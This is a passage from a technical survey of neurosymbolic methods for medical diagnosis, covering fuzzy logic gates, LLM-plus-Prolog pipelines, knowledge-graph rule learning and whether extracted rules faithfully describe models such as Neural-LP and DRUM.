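and(x, y) = a · (1 − w₁(1 − x)) · (1 − w₂(1 − y))

Each condition's weight is the model's estimated probability that the condition is necessary, and a negative weight means that its absence is necessary. The number a is the probability that the conclusion holds when all the measured conditions do, which allows for conditions that nobody measured. If a and both weights are 1, two conditions with truth degrees of 0.9 and 0.7 give their product, 0.63.

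During training, this gate has the same weakness as the other one. With w₁ at 0.5, a patient who lacks the first condition but has the second still scores 0.5. Perreault and colleagues point out that a set of such weights is hard to interpret. For example, a rule for flu might have a weight of 0.80 on fever, −0.65 on vaccination and 0.15 on cough. This would describe an illness that probably requires fever, probably requires not being vaccinated and just possibly requires a cough.

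After training, their program therefore rounds every weight to 1, −1 or 0. It takes the weights one at a time, usually starting with the largest, tries both 0 and the nearest whole value, and keeps whichever gives the smaller error on the training data. The example would probably become "fever and not vaccinated". The program then retrains the thresholds, deletes conditions that do not help, and sets a to the share of cases covered by the rule that belong to the class. This share is the rule's confidence, so readers can easily interpret the number beside each rule. The program learns each threshold's sharpness as well as its position, so a threshold can become a true cut-off.

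Their medical test used 400 records with 24 features to identify chronic kidney disease. The table shows averages over five-fold cross-validation.

| Model | F1 (%) | Number of rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural logic network | 98.1 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Rule-based Representation Learner | 98.9 | 35.0 | 1.1 |
| Optimal decision diagram | 97.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| XGBoost (not interpretable) | 99.0 | – | – |

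The Rule-based Representation Learner also has logical units, but its last layer adds up weighted rules, much as the diabetes model seems to. It gained less than a point of F1 and needed five times as many rules. On these records, rounding barely reduced F1. On a larger census data set the loss was severe, with an F1 of 65.4 per cent against 80.3. The neural logic network there had 69 rules with an average of more than 22 conditions each, too many to be readable.

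Perreault and colleagues then merged their five kidney models and found four rules that together classify all 400 records correctly. A patient has chronic kidney disease if any of these holds, and otherwise does not:

- there is albumin in the urine, haemoglobin is below 14.9 and packed cell volume is below 48.3
- red blood cells are abnormal, haemoglobin is below 14.9 and packed cell volume is below 48.3
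- the patient has diabetes
- red blood cells are abnormal, pus cells are normal, blood pressure is below 77.4, sodium is below 143 and packed cell volume is above 51.3

The model computes these rules, apart from some blurring near the thresholds, so a reader can find its mistakes. The third rule is medically false, since many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. It works here because every patient with diabetes in the 400 records also had kidney disease, but it would produce many false alarms in an ordinary clinic. None of the four rules uses serum creatinine, a standard blood test of kidney function. A doctor could quickly spot both problems from the rules, but not from the F1 score.

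The perfect score means little, because the rules were chosen on the same records they classify. Perreault and colleagues warn against taking it as proof that the rules are right, and present the rules as suggestions for experts to investigate. They also found that separate training runs can produce different rules with the same accuracy. On tic-tac-toe, one run found the eight winning lines for X. Another found the rows and columns but replaced the diagonals with "if a diagonal has no O on it, X wins", which is equivalent in a finished game. Two hospitals could train the same software on the same records and get different explanations, each correctly describing its own model.

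### Embedding scores inside rules

The diabetes and kidney models use tables of measurements and have no embeddings. Sen and colleagues added embeddings to logical neural networks to find missing triples in graphs. They built two versions, and only one keeps the "and" gate.

The gated version learns a separate mixture of relations for each step of a path, as the rule learner Neural LP does. On Alice's graph, it might learn that the first step from the patient should be "has symptom" or "in contact with", and that the next should be "indicates" or "diagnosed with". Because it learns the steps separately, it also gives weight to combinations that make no sense, such as "has symptom" followed by "diagnosed with".

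The other version gives each complete path pattern its own weight, and the weights add up to 1. To score a disease, the program counts the paths of each pattern from the patient to the disease, multiplies each count by the pattern's weight and adds the results. Suppose the pattern through a symptom has a weight of 0.3 and the pattern through a contact has a weight of 0.7. If the patient has one path of each kind to flu but only one symptom path to tuberculosis, flu scores 1.0 and tuberculosis scores 0.3.

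These weights are shares of a total, not confidences, and a pattern that matches many times can add more to a score than one with a larger weight. If Alice had five symptoms that all indicate tuberculosis, tuberculosis would score 1.5 and rank above flu.

To add embeddings, Sen and colleagues replace the count with a score for each path. They first train an embedding model, then use it to give each triple on the path a plausibility rating between 0 and 1, and add the ratings. If the model rates "Alice has symptom fever" at 0.9 and "fever indicates flu" at 0.8, the path scores 1.7. This is meant to steer learning towards patterns that are well supported in the graph, since the program can learn little from rare ones.

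They tested this on four graphs. The one medical graph comes from the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies, and has only 135 entities. The table gives the MRR for two ways of splitting its triples between training and testing.

| Model | 5,216 training triples | 1,959 training triples |
|---|---|---|
| Steps learned separately, with "and" gate | 0.787 | – |
| Whole path patterns | 0.900 | 0.815 |
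| Whole path patterns with embedding scores | 0.945 | 0.876 |
| CP-N3, the embedding used above, alone | 0.933 | 0.766 |
| ComplEx-N3, another embedding, alone | 0.959 | 0.791 |

With plenty of training data, the best plain embedding was slightly ahead of the hybrid. With less than half as much, the hybrid led by 0.085, and even the rules alone beat both embedding models. This is a better argument for rules in medicine than a small gain on a large benchmark, because data on many diseases are scarce. But the graph is tiny and contains no patients, and the two columns use different test triples, so comparing them doesn't give the exact amount each model loses with less training data.

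The best-performing rule learner replaces the "and" gate with a weighted count of paths, which is simpler and still fairly easy to follow. A user can sort the patterns by weight to see which ones the model relies on, and deleting a triple removes every path that uses it from the score. If someone removed Bob's flu diagnosis from the graph, the score for flu would immediately lose the contact path's contribution, without retraining.

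Once the embedding scores are added, the list of patterns no longer fully explains a patient's score, because the user can see which facts the model used but not how highly it rated each one. Two patients with the same paths to flu can have different scores because the vectors rate their triples differently, and the weights don't show why. Adding the ratings along a path also departs from the meaning of "and". A path with triples rated 0.9 and 0.1 counts as 1.0, the same as a path with two triples rated 0.5, while a strict "and" would give the first path almost no credit.

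## Letting rules draw the diagnosis from what a network supplies

A designer can avoid blurred logic gates by keeping the learned model out of the reasoning. The model supplies facts about the patient or candidate medical knowledge, and an explicit reasoner works out the diagnosis. MYCIN used such a reasoner in the 1970s, although physicians typed in the facts and people wrote all the rules. When the reasoner alone makes the diagnosis, its trace records exactly how it got from the facts to the answer, and anyone who disagrees with a rule can change it. But the trace can't show whether the facts were right, so errors tend to come from the input instead.

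### Proposing knowledge for experts to check

The learned model can run entirely before any patient arrives. The German company medicalvalues makes diagnostic software for hospitals and laboratories, built on a knowledge graph that covers more than 380 diseases. Medical experts wrote diagnosis paths for these diseases from rules about examinations, laboratory tests and images. The rule for cholestasis (impaired bile flow), for example, includes raised bilirubin and raised alkaline phosphatase. The paths are valid but incomplete, so *Refining Diagnosis Paths for Medical Diagnosis based on an Augmented Knowledge Graph* (Heilig, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2022) uses embeddings to look for missing conditions.

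They temporarily added records to the graph from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. A program labelled each laboratory value as decreased, normal or increased, and linked each patient to these results and to the disease recorded at admission. The graph grew from about 25,000 links to 1.7 million. Random walks turn the enlarged graph into vectors, as in Walking RDF and OWL. A classifier then takes the vectors of a rule and a possible condition and estimates whether the condition belongs in the rule. An expert reviews the proposed conditions, and the rule engine that diagnoses patients never uses the vectors.

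To test the classifier, Heilig and colleagues hid a quarter of the known links between conditions and rules. The best version had an F1 of 0.93 with the patient records and 0.81 without them. New proposals were much harder to assess. A medical expert rated 318 of them, covering six diseases:

| Expert's verdict | Proposals |
|---|---|
| clearly correct | 37 |
| uncertain but plausible | 24 |
| uncertain and unlikely | 11 |
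| clearly wrong | 2 |
| impossible to judge | 244 |

Both wrong proposals concerned ferritin, a protein that stores iron. Low ferritin is a key sign of iron-deficiency anaemia, but the classifier proposed the opposite. Only 1,423 of the 3,529 patients with this anaemia had a ferritin measurement, and Heilig and colleagues suspect that many were in hospital for another reason. Most of the ferritin values in the database were above the normal range. Inflammation raises ferritin, so the classifier may have learned a pattern common to intensive-care patients rather than a sign of the anaemia.

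The expert could catch this mistake because the proposal was a short, readable statement. In a model that ranks diseases by vectors, the same false pattern would have affected the ranking without giving a doctor anything to read. But readability did not help with the 244 proposals the expert couldn't judge, because the classifier gives no reasons. Heilig and colleagues suggest showing the expert relevant patient files or published articles. They tested only the proposed conditions, so it is still unknown whether the enlarged paths diagnose patients better.

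A language model can also draft whole rules. Kim and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, had three models translate the World Health Organization's criteria for four mood disorders into Datalog, a programming language for logical rules. The best program, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, diagnosed 22 of 30 test patients correctly. Kim and Wang read the program and found that it identified current mood episodes but based the diagnosis only on the patient's history. The criteria require a "history of" certain episodes, and GPT-4o had taken the phrase literally. After they corrected the program, it diagnosed all 30 correctly.

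The reference diagnoses came from another program, which Kim and Wang had written by hand and checked against the manual, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The correction is the more useful result, because a person found the fault by reading, and one repair fixed it for every patient without retraining. Before the correction, however, GPT-4o's program made only seven correct diagnoses on the first ten patients, while GPT-4o made nine when it saw the patient data directly.

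### Turning a clinical note into facts

In most hybrid systems of this kind, the learned model works on each patient. Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, use GPT-4o to extract facts from a free-text note and then apply rules written in Prolog, another logic language. In their example, a 58-year-old smoker has had chest heaviness for ten days, usually after climbing stairs. His troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is normal. The language model extracts the chest pain, the trigger (exertion), the smoking and the normal troponin, and a second pass checks each fact against the note. One of the Prolog rules then applies:

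stable angina ← chest pain ∧ brought on by exertion ∧ a risk factor ∧ no raised troponin

To handle uncertainty, the system gives each symptom a weight from 0 to 1, using cues such as "mild" or "severe". It scores each disease by the strongest rule that supports it (ρ), multiplies this by how common the disease is in people like the patient (π), and rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(disease) = ρπ / (sum of ρπ over all candidate diseases)

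Suppose the rules support flu at 0.6 and tuberculosis at 0.9 for Alice, while 3 in 100 people like her have flu and 1 in 1,000 have tuberculosis. Multiplying each disease's support by its prevalence gives 0.018 for flu and 0.0009 for tuberculosis, which normalize to 0.95 and 0.05. The formula does not ensure that these values are calibrated probabilities.

Fan and colleagues tested the system on generated patient descriptions, questions patients sent to the website iCliniq, and hospital records from MIMIC-IV. The table shows how often each method ranked a correct diagnosis first and what share of extracted symptoms were wrong.

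| Data | Rules without weights or prevalence (%) | GPT-4o alone (%) | Full system (%) | Wrong symptoms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| generated descriptions | 37.4 | 39.0 | 44.8 | 1.28 |
| iCliniq questions | 32.6 | 48.6 | 42.0 | 0.88 |
| iCliniq, after removing unsuitable cases | – | 49.9 | 47.0 | – |
| MIMIC-IV records | – | 53.3 | 57.2 | 0.65 |

The full system did better than GPT-4o on the generated descriptions and the hospital records but worse on the patients' own questions (iCliniq). The generated descriptions follow rule-like patterns, which should favour a rule-based system. Fan and colleagues attribute the weaker iCliniq result to ambiguous wording and to the system's reliance on GPT-4o for extraction. The comparison models date from 2024 (GPT-4o) and 2025 (o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1), so the results are weak evidence of how the system would compare with current models. Processing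 1,000 cases with the full system cost $7.61, about half as much as with GPT-4o alone ($14.68), but took 49 minutes instead of 27.

Doctors can adjust this system easily. In the chest-pain example, a cardiologist who finds the pain atypical lowers its weight, and the score for angina drops from 0.72 to 0.55. Tracing where the weight came from is harder, because the system blends the wording of the note with the similarity between the patient's vector and those of earlier patients, drawn from about 100,000 cases.

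The published formula for the blend also makes a patient's symptom weights add up to 1, while a rule needs an activation above 0.4 to fire. In fuzzy logic, the truth value of an "and" cannot exceed that of its weakest part. The weakest of three symptoms can have a weight of at most 1/3, so a rule that requires three weighted symptoms could never fire. The program presumably rescales the weights somewhere, in which case a doctor who sees "chest pain, 0.8" cannot tell what 0.8 means.

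The trace also does not come entirely from the reasoner, because a language model writes out the proof tree and the confidence formula adds up the paths in that tree. Fan and colleagues state that symbolic inference is not the system's primary decision mechanism. The Prolog component gives an exact trace, but that trace may not account for the whole ranking.

### A valid proof of the wrong diagnosis

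Even a trace that accounts for the whole diagnosis can lead to the wrong one. Take an invented patient, also a smoker, whose note reads: "Chest tightness for two days. Comes on at rest, not with exertion. Troponin normal." New chest pain at rest can mean unstable angina, an emergency that may lead to a heart attack. Suppose the language model overlooks the word "not" and records exertion as the trigger. The reasoner then checks the angina rule above:

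| Condition in the rule | Extracted fact | What the note says |
|---|---|---|
| chest pain | chest pain | chest tightness |
| brought on by exertion | exertion | not with exertion |
| a risk factor | smoking | smoker |
| no raised troponin | troponin normal | troponin normal |

Every condition holds, so the reasoner concludes that the patient has stable angina, which doctors usually treat without hospital admission. The rule is reasonable and the reasoner has applied it correctly, so anyone who checks the proof without seeing the note will find nothing wrong. If the model had read the note correctly, the rule would not have fired, and a doctor would have had a reason to look more closely.

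An omission can do as much harm as a misreading. Prolog treats "no raised troponin" as true whenever it cannot prove that troponin is raised, which is the opposite of the open-world assumption. If another patient has chest pain on exertion and a raised troponin, but the language model skips the laboratory result, the heart attack rule fails because it requires a raised troponin. The angina rule still applies, and the patient gets the milder diagnosis with a complete proof. A safer angina rule would require a recorded normal troponin.

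These errors differ from the reasoning shortcuts that hybrid models can learn in training, because a single misreading can cause them. If each patient has ten extracted facts and errors occur independently, the table's error rates of 0.65 to 1.28 per cent mean that about 6 to 12 per cent of patients have at least one wrong fact, though not all of these would change the diagnosis. The true rates may be higher, because GPT-4o both extracted the facts and judged the errors, so it may have missed mistakes that it tends to make itself.

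The results are less favourable when models are compared with human readers, at least for small models. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and Zhang (2026) had three locally run language models fill in 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The best model averaged 86 per cent accuracy. The models were good at dates and measurements, but people did better with clinical terms and negation, the kind of wording that caused the error in the invented case.

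One safeguard is to extract the facts twice and withhold the answer if the two versions disagree. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, tested this on 1,100 medical calculations, such as clinical scores, in which a language model reads the values and an ordinary program does the arithmetic. With a model called Seed, the system answered 78.0 per cent of the questions, and 92.9 per cent of those answers were right. With DeepSeek, it answered 66.6 per cent, and 95.2 per cent of those were right. Even when both extractions agreed, about one answer in 14 was wrong with Seed and one in 21 with DeepSeek.

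Agreement can't catch an error that the model makes both times. On questions about contracts, Li and colleagues also tried having a language model compare the extracted facts with the source text. This check withheld 63 of DeepSeek's 252 remaining wrong answers but only 8 of Seed's 128, along with 51 and 14 correct answers, respectively. They recommend showing users the source evidence. In the invented case, a doctor who saw "brought on by exertion" next to the words "not with exertion" would probably spot the mistake.

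### Turning recordings into rules about a disease

Errors in reading the inputs do more harm when they depend on the disease. Singh, Tenali and colleagues (2026) analysed 162 recordings of verbal fluency tests in *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*. In these tests, people have a minute to name as many animals or vegetables as they can, or words that begin with F or L. Some participants were healthy, and others had mild cognitive impairment, which can precede Alzheimer's disease. Despite the title, the system produces general rules about how impairment affects speech and does not diagnose individuals.

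The speech-recognition model WhisperX transcribes the recording, and the medical language model MedGemma picks out the valid answers. Short conventional programs then compute eight variables, including the number of words, their average length and the speech rate. Each variable becomes "low" or "high" depending on whether it is below or above the average. These values go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with a table of probabilities for each variable.

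A language model drew the diagram because 162 recordings are too few to learn one reliably. Its diagram included 80 per cent of the influences in an expert's diagram, but 43 per cent of the influences it drew were not in the expert's. The probabilities came from the recordings.

The last step compares the two groups. Suppose the network gives a 70 per cent chance of a low word count for impaired people and 30 per cent for healthy people. The system then outputs the rule "cognitive impairment lowers the number of words", with a strength of (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.2. Across the category and letter tasks, the system found all seven influences that the experts had listed beforehand, each with the right direction. The experts agreed with eight of the nine others it found and were unsure about the last, that impairment leads to longer words in the letter task.

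The number of rules is not evidence in itself, because even a small gap between the groups produces a rule when there are two groups, two levels for each variable and no minimum difference. The eight variables and two tasks gave 16 rules, the most possible. The agreement on direction is better evidence, though the experts already expected many of these patterns.

The recordings are the weak point. Correcting the transcripts by hand changed impaired participants' word counts by an average of 9.1 per cent in the category tasks and 18.0 per cent in the letter tasks, compared with 3.9 and 8.4 per cent for healthy participants. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that features of impaired speech, such as low volume, lead to more recognition errors.

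In the category tasks, correction raised the average count from 26.6 to 27.4 words for impaired people and from 35.6 to 35.8 for healthy people. The gap between the groups fell from 9.0 words to 8.4, so a small part of the apparent effect of the disease came from the software. The rule "cognitive impairment lowers the number of words" still holds after correction, but a weaker rule might not. In the letter tasks, the share of each group with a high word count typically differed by about 21 percentage points from the share in hand-annotated data.

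Singh and colleagues also let the rules correct the inputs. If a participant in the L task seems to have said "back", a program rejects the word, and the language model can suggest a similar-sounding one that fits, such as "lack". This brought the data about 14 per cent closer to the hand annotations. But the participant may really have said "back", and the correction would then erase a sign of the impairment the test is meant to detect. The researchers warn against this in their instructions to the model, and they acknowledge that the corrections rely on the transcript, not the sound.

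### Weights set by hand

Das (2026), in *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping*, largely avoids these input problems by starting from tables of symptoms and test results. The system, CKG Reasoner, has detailed profiles of dengue, malaria and influenza, and its weights are fixed in advance. It never trains on patients' diagnoses. For each disease, every finding has four settings: how characteristic it is, how important it is clinically, how strongly its presence supports the disease, and how strongly a mismatch counts against it. The contributions of a finding are

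- support = f(match) × characteristic × importance × strength
- contradiction = f(1 − match) × contradiction strength

Here "match" measures how well the patient's result fits the disease profile, from 0 to 1, and f is a curve that rises from almost 0 to 0.99. A perfectly matched finding labelled "hallmark" (0.85), of "major" importance (0.75) and with "strong" support (0.8), contributes 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50. The reasoner adds up the support, subtracts the contradictions, and divides by the score a textbook patient would get on the same findings. Missing results therefore do not count against a disease.

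The trace shows all these numbers, but not why a hallmark finding counts 0.85. Das based the medical content mainly on guidance from bodies such as the World Health Organization and describes the numerical scales as engineering choices that the guidelines do not necessarily prescribe. If an expert moved the finding from "hallmark" to "major" (0.70 on the same scale), its contribution would fall to 0.42. When Das set every importance weight to 1, however, the results for malaria and influenza did not change, and those for the two dengue groups in the test changed only slightly. This suggests that the results are robust, but also that this part of the encoded medical knowledge had very little effect on them.

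K-means, a standard clustering method, divides all the patients in a data set into two groups using four numbers for each patient: the evidence score, two measures of similarity to the disease profile, and the completeness of the record. The group with the higher average scores gets the positive label, so the final label depends only indirectly on the traced score.

A patient's diagnosis therefore depends on the other patients. Suppose each patient has a single score, and three patients at one hospital score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The clustering puts 0.5 in a group of its own, so that patient is positive. At another hospital the scores are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and the patient with 0.5 is negative. The trace would be the same for both patients who score 0.5.

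Das tested the system on six data sets. The table also gives the F1 of logistic regression, a simple model trained on diagnoses, and the F1 that would result from calling every patient positive, calculated from the numbers of patients. Das tested the logistic regression on only a fifth of each data set, so the comparison is rough.

| Data set | Patients | With the disease | CKG Reasoner | Logistic regression | Everyone positive |
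|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dengue, symptoms and antibody tests | 1,000 | 533 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.695 |
| B: dengue, mostly blood counts | 1,523 | 1,042 | 0.634 | 0.682 | 0.812 |
| C: malaria | 2,190 | 1,068 | 0.695 | 0.699 | 0.656 |
| D: influenza | 4,569 | 1,493 | 0.842 | 0.826 | 0.493 |
| E: dengue, blood counts | 989 | 644 | 0.936 | 0.943 | 0.789 |
| F: dengue, symptoms and blood counts | 1,018 | 697 | 0.917 | 0.993 | 0.813 |

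The range from 0.634 to 0.996 mostly reflects what the records contain. Data set A includes specific tests for dengue, and even logistic regression classified its test patients perfectly. In data set B, the system was right about only 55.8 per cent of patients, whereas diagnosing dengue in everyone would have been right for 68.4 per cent. The influenza records include a PCR test that matches the reference diagnosis exactly. Removing the PCR result alone changed nothing, probably because the rapid antigen test carried much the same information. Removing both tests reduced F1 from 0.842 to 0.555, not far above the 0.493 from calling everyone positive. The 0.842 therefore measures how well the system combines test results rather than how well it recognises influenza before testing.

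Clustering on the traced evidence score alone did at least as well as the full method in all four data sets where Das tried it. For influenza it gave an F1 of 1.000, as expected with the PCR result included. The full method's final step thus made the label harder to explain and, in three of the four data sets, less accurate.

### Findings that no rule covers

Explicit reasoners are also limited to the diseases and findings that somebody has encoded. Some of the iCliniq patients had diseases that were missing from Fan and colleagues' knowledge base, so the rules could not have diagnosed them. CKG Reasoner ranks only dengue, malaria and influenza, and would still rank those three for a patient with typhoid. In data set E, it skipped the red-cell count and the breakdown of white-cell types because they matched nothing in its profiles.

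MYCIN at least alerted the physician when it did not recognise a bacterium. A learned model that supplies findings to the rules can hide such a gap. The gallbladder system in *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* uses vectors to match each extracted finding to the most similar term in its knowledge base before any rule applies. This handles synonyms well, but even a finding with no true equivalent has a most similar term. Unless the system rejects weak matches, a rule may fire on a finding that the patient doesn't have.

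Das's system reports how complete the evidence is and lists important findings that are missing. But it counts only findings that appear in its disease profiles and are recorded for at least one patient in the data set. In data set E, the profiles used four blood measurements, so a patient with all four measured can get a completeness score of 100 per cent and a confidence level of "High", even if nobody has asked about fever.

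## Whether extracted rules match the model they describe

A reasoner that applies written rules leaves a record of its steps. Many hybrid models instead learn numbers from data, and a separate program then turns those numbers into rules for people to read. These rules may describe the model incorrectly. Logicians can prove whether the rules match the model for a few kinds of model, but for the rest, researchers can only measure how often the rules and the model give the same answer.

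### Soundness, completeness and faithfulness

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, complained that developers of rule-learning models often claimed without justification that the extracted rules "explain" the model, and judged the rules by reading through them. Their alternative is to give the model and the rules the same graph and compare the triples that each adds to it:

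- The rules are sound if they add only triples that the model also predicts.
- The rules are complete if they add every triple that the model predicts.
- The rules are faithful if they are both sound and complete.

If a model predicts flu but not tuberculosis for Alice, the shorter of her two rules is unsound because it predicts both. Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone, because an empty list of rules is always sound and a rule that predicts every disease for every patient is always complete.

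Formally faithful rules must give the same predictions as the model on every possible graph, including graphs of patients who were not in its training data. This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the predictions, and the model may calculate them by different steps than the rules do. The rules are still useful to a doctor. If the model predicts flu, the patient meets the conditions of at least one rule for flu, and if a correction to the record means that no rule for flu applies, the model no longer predicts it.

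### Learning rules by multiplying matrices

*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural-LP, which stores each relation as a square table with one row and one column per entity. A cell contains 1 if the triple is in the graph and 0 if it is not. Multiplying the table for "in contact with" by the table for "diagnosed with" gives a new table that counts the paths between each pair of entities through those two relations. To fill in the cell for Alice and flu, the program multiplies "Alice in contact with z" by "z diagnosed with flu" for every entity z and adds up the results. Bob contributes 1 × 1, so the cell contains 1. If Alice had also been in contact with Carol, who has flu too, it would contain 2.

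PoLo's agent picks one path at a time, but Neural-LP considers all of them at once. At each step a neural network gives every relation a weight, and the program blends the tables in those proportions before multiplying. Training adjusts the weights until known triples score highly. As an invented example, suppose the weights for "diagnosed with" are 0.4 on "has symptom" and 0.6 on "in contact with" at step one, then 0.3 on "indicates" and 0.7 on "diagnosed with" at step two. A rule's score is the product of its weights:

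| Path from patient to disease | Score |
|---|---|
| in contact with, then diagnosed with | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| has symptom, then diagnosed with | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| in contact with, then indicates | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| has symptom, then indicates | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |

Flu scores 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54 for Alice, and tuberculosis scores 0.12. The two middle rules are senseless combinations of the kind that learning each step separately produces. They match nothing in this graph, so they do not affect the prediction, but both appear above a sensible rule in the list.

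Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) proved in *DRUM* that a model that learns one set of weights per step cannot avoid mixing rules. If it learns two rules of the same length with no step in common, at least one mixture of their steps must score as high as the weaker rule. With three-step rules, there are at least two such mixtures. Their model, DRUM, adds up several sub-models, each with its own weights. One sub-model can then specialise in contacts and another in symptoms, so the mixtures need not appear.

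Sadeghian and colleagues trained Neural-LP and DRUM on a graph of family relationships and gave the sorted lists of rules to two computer science students, who did not know which system had produced each list. The students counted the correct rules before the first mistake. For "sister" the counts were 3 for Neural-LP and 10 for DRUM, for "father" 2 and 5, and for "uncle" 6 each. One of Neural-LP's top three rules for "son" was that a person's brother is that person's son. DRUM also predicted better on the small graph of medical vocabulary (UMLS), with an MRR of 0.81 against 0.75 for rules of up to two steps. The students did not judge any medical rules, but the proof applies to any graph.

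### When one contact is not enough

Better-sorted rules can still misdescribe how the model scores a prediction. Yang and colleagues describe the score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that support the prediction, but the matrix calculation counts a rule once for every path that matches it.

Wang and colleagues use a small DRUM model to show the problem. The model puts a weight of 1 on "in contact with" at step one, 1 on "diagnosed with" at step two, and 0 on everything else. It predicts a triple when the score exceeds 1.5. Alice's score for flu is the number of flu patients she has been in contact with, so the model predicts that she has flu only if there are at least two.

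The usual extraction method lists every rule whose score passes some cut-off. Here the only candidate is "if a patient has been in contact with someone who has flu, the patient has flu", with a score of 1 × 1 = 1. The program can keep it or drop it:

| Flu patients Alice has met | Model | If the rule is kept | If the rule is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no flu | no flu | no flu |
| 1 | no flu | flu | no flu |
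| 2 | flu | flu | no flu |

The list is unsound if it includes the rule, because the rule requires only one flu contact and the model requires two. Without the rule, the list is incomplete, and the doctor of a patient with two flu contacts sees a diagnosis with no explanation.

Wang and colleagues prove that the extracted rules are always sound if the cut-off is at least as high as the model's threshold, and that for some models any lower cut-off is unsafe. But when they extracted rules at the safe cut-off from DRUM models trained on twelve general-knowledge and vocabulary graphs, with four thresholds for each, the rules accounted for at most 7 per cent of the predictions, and in several cases for none.

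No set of ordinary rules can match the model in the flu example. If a set of ordinary rules diagnoses Alice when she has met Bob and Carol, it must also diagnose her when she has met only Bob. Replacing Carol with Bob throughout the graph keeps every condition true, because two variables in a rule may stand for the same person. The model, however, does not diagnose Alice after one contact. The same idea underlies Wang and colleagues' theorem that some DRUM models match no ordinary rule set.

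### Rules that count

The repair is to let rules require that two letters stand for different things. The flu model then has an exactly faithful description:

diagnosed with(x, y) ← in contact with(x, z) ∧ diagnosed with(z, y) ∧ in contact with(x, w) ∧ diagnosed with(w, y) ∧ z ≠ w

A doctor can read this as "contact with two different people who have the disease". But the condition z ≠ w compares names in the graph, so if a clerk has entered Bob twice, Bob counts as two people. The model also counts him as two people, so the rule still matches the model.

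Wang and colleagues give a procedure that extracts such rules from any DRUM model. It lists every path pattern the model can use, works out how many matches of each could matter, and checks their combinations, keeping those whose total score exceeds the threshold. The number of combinations can be very large even for Alice's graph, which has only four relations. Since a path can follow each relation forwards or backwards, there are 8 one-step patterns and 64 two-step patterns. A one-step pattern either matches or does not. If each two-step pattern could matter with zero, one or two matches, the procedure would have to check 2⁸ × 3⁶⁴ combinations, nearly 10³³, for a single kind of conclusion. Dropping patterns with zero weight reduces this number, but Wang and colleagues concede that the method may be impractical.

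Wang and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation, for a graph that does not change. For each prediction on that graph, the program collects all the paths that contributed and turns them into one counting rule. The rules are sound on any graph and complete on that graph, and extraction took less than three minutes on every benchmark. A hospital's records change every day, though, and a new patient may get a prediction that no rule on the list covers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can also be hard to read because they have many conditions.

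### Simpler models with exact rules

Another option is to change the model so that ordinary rules are enough to describe it. Tena Cucala and colleagues showed that the rules extracted from Neural-LP are neither sound nor complete in general. They then modified Neural-LP so that its extracted rules are always faithful, and the modified version classified about as well as the original on several benchmarks.

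Wang and colleagues made two such versions of DRUM. In one, SMDRUM, each sub-model uses only the best path to a disease instead of counting paths, and the program adds up the sub-models' results. Ten flu contacts then count the same as one, but a contact and a symptom can still add up, so SMDRUM can represent the longer of Alice's rules. Extracting its full rule set can still take too long because the sub-models combine in so many ways.

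MMDRUM uses the score of its best sub-model instead of adding the sub-models' scores. A disease's score is the score of the best single rule that reaches it. This is also the simplest way AnyBURL combines its rules. The program gets a faithful rule set by listing every rule that scores above the threshold. However, MMDRUM can't represent any rule that needs two separate lines of evidence, such as a matching symptom and a contact. This is a serious limitation for diagnosis because doctors combine findings all the time.

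The table gives the average F1, in per cent, for each family of benchmarks. None of them is medical.

| Benchmarks | MMDRUM | SMDRUM | DRUM | Neural-LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (FB15k-237, 4 sets) | 52.7 | 52.7 | 53.9 | 50.8 |
| Facts from the web (NELL-995, 4 sets) | 60.6 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 57.5 |
| Relations between words (WN18RR, 4 sets) | 56.7 | 61.0 | 66.7 | 23.3 |
| Family relationships (1 set) | 93.1 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

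On general knowledge, exact rules hardly reduced accuracy. MMDRUM's low average on the web facts comes from one set, where its F1 was 31.9 against 85.4 for DRUM. On the other three sets, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other. MMDRUM did worse on the word relations, almost entirely because its precision was lower, at 37.0 to 68.2 per cent against 93.6 to 100 per cent for DRUM. A model that accepts one path as readily as several probably produces more false positives, and a faithful rule accurately describes how the model reached each one.

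On the family graph, many of SMDRUM's more complicated rules were irrelevant, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. This is a good argument for faithful extraction, because the rules were the model's own and a reader could use them to see the model's fault.

### Rules with branches

*GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) is designed to learn rules whose conditions can branch and loop, as in the longer of Alice's rules, and to avoid the counting problem. For every pair of letters in a rule, it learns a probability distribution over the relations that might link them. It then narrows down the entities each letter could stand for, and the worst-fitting condition limits the score.

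During training, GLIDR blends many possible rules, and Johnson and colleagues point out that the blend need not match any one of them. To extract a rule, their program keeps the most probable relations for each link until they account for a quarter of the probability, joining them with "or" if there are several. If the most probable relation had 30 per cent, the extracted rule would include only that relation for the link, although the relations making up the other 70 per cent would still affect the model's scores.

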